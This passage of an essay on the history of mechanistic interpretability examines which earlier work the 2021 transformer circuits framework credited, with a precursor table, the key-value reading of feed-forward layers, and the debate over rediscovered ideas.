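Elhage and colleagues do not name Veit and colleagues, Abnar and Zuidema, or Geva and colleagues in the article's prose. Their references may still include these groups' papers, because they often refer to several papers at once without naming who wrote them, as they do with the critiques of attention as explanation. But they do not acknowledge a debt to these three groups in the text or compare the framework with their work.

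The paper's statement of contributions names Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah as the framework's developers and says that "it's impossible to disentangle" everyone's part in it. Its examples all concern work within the team. Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, for instance, and Neel Nanda improved the team's thinking about how heads compose. The acknowledgements thank several outside researchers for correspondence that clarified the team's thinking, but don't specify which ideas it affected. One of these researchers is Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2021 study of interpretability illusions in BERT, so the team was in contact with people elsewhere who worked on language-processing models.

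The table gives the evidence for each precursor. The five claims are that (1) the stream is a sum, (2) layers communicate only through it, (3) the computation expands into paths, (4) components have readable effects on the vocabulary scores, and (5) where a head attends is separable from what it moves. A precursor is marked "built on" if the 2021 paper acknowledges drawing on it, and "recombined" if the paper presents its method as a variation on it.

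| Precursor | Date | Claims anticipated | Treatment in the 2021 paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs and highway networks | 1997–2015 | 1, in part | A footnote traces the stream to them | Built on, through the architecture |
| He and colleagues' unrolled sum | 2016 | 1 | Residual networks receive credit, but the text does not discuss this equation | Probably arrived at separately |
| Veit and colleagues | 2016 | 3 | Not named in the prose | No stated link, but a possible route through Dong and colleagues |
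| Early studies of attention heads | 2017–2019 | None directly | The authors say they follow their lead | Built on |
| Distill Circuits thread | 2020–2021 | None | Model for the whole project | Built on |
| Shazeer and colleagues | 2020 | Algebra of 5 | Named as another expression of the same structure | Probably arrived at separately |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | 2020 | Most of 5 | Named for value-weighted attention | Probably arrived at separately |
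| Abnar and Zuidema | 2020 | 3, and part of 1 | Not named in the prose | No stated link |
| nostalgebraist | 2020 | 4 | Discussed under its own heading | Recombined |
| Geva and colleagues | 2020 | 1 and 4, for feed-forward layers | Not named in the prose | No stated link, but the paper derives the same formula |
| Dong and colleagues | 2021 | 3, and the algebra of 5 | Named as the most striking example of earlier mathematics | Probably arrived at separately |

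The "probably" verdicts depend on wording, such as "also" for Kobayashi and colleagues and "the same structure we find" for Dong and colleagues, so a draft or an email could overturn any of them. The paper most plainly credits earlier work for its architecture, aims and way of studying networks, not for its algebra. Claim 2 has no row of its own because its only documented source is the team's experiments on neurons.

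### The gap at the feed-forward layers

The omission of Geva and colleagues' work matters most because they had studied the feed-forward layers, where Elhage and colleagues had the least success. Elhage and colleagues had seen good reasons for the neurons in these layers to be easy to interpret. The nonlinear function should make each neuron more likely to represent one thing. A layer also has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and information can bypass them, so there is less need for one neuron to represent several things.

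An appendix to the 2021 paper contains both halves of the key-value reading of feed-forward layers. It expands a neuron's input into tokens, which amounts to decoding the key. It also uses the product W_U W_O to give the neuron's effect on each token's score, which amounts to decoding the value. Geva and colleagues had applied this second projection to every neuron in their model a year earlier. Elhage and colleagues remark that the projection gives "a lot of extra traction" on a network's last feed-forward layer, but they report no such analysis.

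In February 2023, Olah added a summary of later research to the article. He again calls the lack of progress on feed-forward layers the paper's biggest weakness, and he lists Miller and Neo's discovery of a single interpretable neuron for the word "an" among the advances. The 2020 study had already described neurons that promoted one word, such as "part" or "each", in suitable contexts. Olah still does not mention that study, and he does not mention its 2022 successor either.

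### Joining the memories to the stream

The 2022 follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues made the additive stream central to the key-value reading. They treated the vector at each position as a changing distribution over the vocabulary, and each feed-forward layer as an update to it. If x is the stream before the layer, mᵢ is a neuron's coefficient, vᵢ is its value and e_w is the unembedding row for token w, then, leaving out normalisation,

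p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m₁ e_w · v₁) × exp(m₂ e_w · v₂) × …

When a neuron adds its vector to the stream, it therefore multiplies each word's weight in the prediction by some factor. In the two-dimensional transformer, the logits before the neuron are 4 for "mat", 2 for "dog" and 2 for "ran". The neuron leaves the weight of "mat" unchanged, multiplies that of "dog" by e⁻³ (about 0.05) and multiplies that of "ran" by e (about 2.7). As a result, "ran" goes from about 14% as likely as "mat" to about 37% as likely.

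This joins claims 1 and 4 at the level of single neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also used it to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, by switching on a few neurons whose values promoted harmless words. Such an intervention is better evidence than a list of top tokens because it changes what the model writes.

Later in 2022, Dar and colleagues extended the vocabulary reading to all of a transformer's main weight matrices, including those of its attention heads. Their method needs no input text. To read a neuron's key k, suppose the stream vector x is approximately a weighted sum of token embeddings, x ≈ Σ_w c_w e_w. Then

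x · k ≈ Σ_w c_w (e_w · k)

so the tokens with the largest e_w · k are those that most excite the neuron. For attention heads, they multiplied the merged query–key and value–output matrices by the embeddings on both sides, which gives the same kind of token-to-token tables as the QK and OV circuits. The 2021 paper had derived those tables by tracing paths through small models. Dar and colleagues applied them to layers throughout larger models that also had feed-forward layers.

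The tables are exact in a one-layer attention-only model, but in the middle of a deep model they describe a head well only if the earlier layers wrote in the same directions as the embeddings. Dar and colleagues tested this assumption partly by using it to match up the parameters of different models that shared a vocabulary, and to build a classifier, without training it, by translating weights from one model into another. Both would have been difficult if the vocabulary directions had no meaning inside the network.

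### Whether earlier engagement would have helped

A closer reading of the 2020 study would probably have helped the 2021 paper describe how neurons affect the output. The 2021 paper already had the formula, and Geva and colleagues had shown that it was most informative in the upper layers. Even a partial account of the last few feed-forward layers would have covered weights on which the paper reports almost nothing.

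The 2020 study would have helped less with tracing paths through the network. To follow a path from one neuron to another, a researcher has to know what each neuron represents, and the study's annotators often found several patterns for one key. If a neuron responds to several different things, the researcher can't tell from its weights which of them matters on a given input. The 2020 results are therefore partly evidence of the problem that stopped Elhage and colleagues.

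In his 2023 summary, Olah cites Black and colleagues for strong evidence that typical neurons in transformers respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work eventually made progress by replacing the neurons with learned features. Those features still have keys and values, so the memory formula applies to them as it did to neurons.

### The charge of rediscovery

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a broader complaint about the community that grew up around this work. He argued in a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety had repeatedly rediscovered or renamed ideas from other fields. One of his examples was superposition, the idea that networks represent more features in a vector than it has dimensions, which he compared to older research on "entangled"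 representations.

In their 2024 paper *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe looked at the history behind the split. Wiegreffe had earlier co-written the 2019 defence of attention as an explanation. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical sense requires a claim about causes, and a broader one covers any study of a model's insides. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers or, more loosely, to the whole field of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the term to a divide between researchers who were already interpreting language models and a separate community that formed alongside them.

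The 2021 paper gives the complaint some support. "Residual stream" is a new name for vectors that other researchers called embeddings or hidden states, and a virtual attention head is one of the paths that Dong and colleagues had written down. But Elhage and colleagues give the older term and their reasons for replacing it, and they credit Dong and colleagues and Kobayashi and colleagues. The complaint is strongest for feed-forward layers, where existing research addressed a problem that Elhage and colleagues described as unsolved.

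Elhage and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism in their related-work section. They say they cannot do justice to the research on BERT and similar models, which was by then so large that it had a nickname, "Bertology", and they refer readers to a review by Rogers and colleagues. They say they engaged less with its largest strand, probing, because they had decided not to study the stream directly and preferred to work upwards from mechanisms. This is a reasonable answer for probing, but it doesn't cover the key-value study, which examined individual weights and came out at the end of December 2020, too late for Rogers and colleagues to include it in their review that year.

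### The same ideas in surveys and courses

Later surveys present the separate lines of work together. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues is an example. *Paper Review* (2025), a reader's summary of the primer, gives the version for a transformer with two attention layers and one head in each:

f(x) = x W_U + x W¹_OV W_U + x W²_OV W_U + x W¹_OV W²_OV W_U

The summary introduces these four terms by stating that residual networks "work as ensembles of shallow networks", then identifies the last term as a virtual attention head. It thus merges the 2016 account of ResNets with the 2021 framework. This is sound here because the formula reduces each head to its OV matrix, which makes every layer linear, but it would not be sound for the image networks in which the ensemble view began. The phrase "work as" is also stronger than Veit and colleagues' "behave like".

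Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, teaches a class on the primer, the 2021 framework and the paper by Dar and colleagues, so students learn one notation for all three. The course page describes the framework as the post that "introduced the idea of the residual stream", a larger claim than Elhage and colleagues made in their footnote on the Schmidhuber group.
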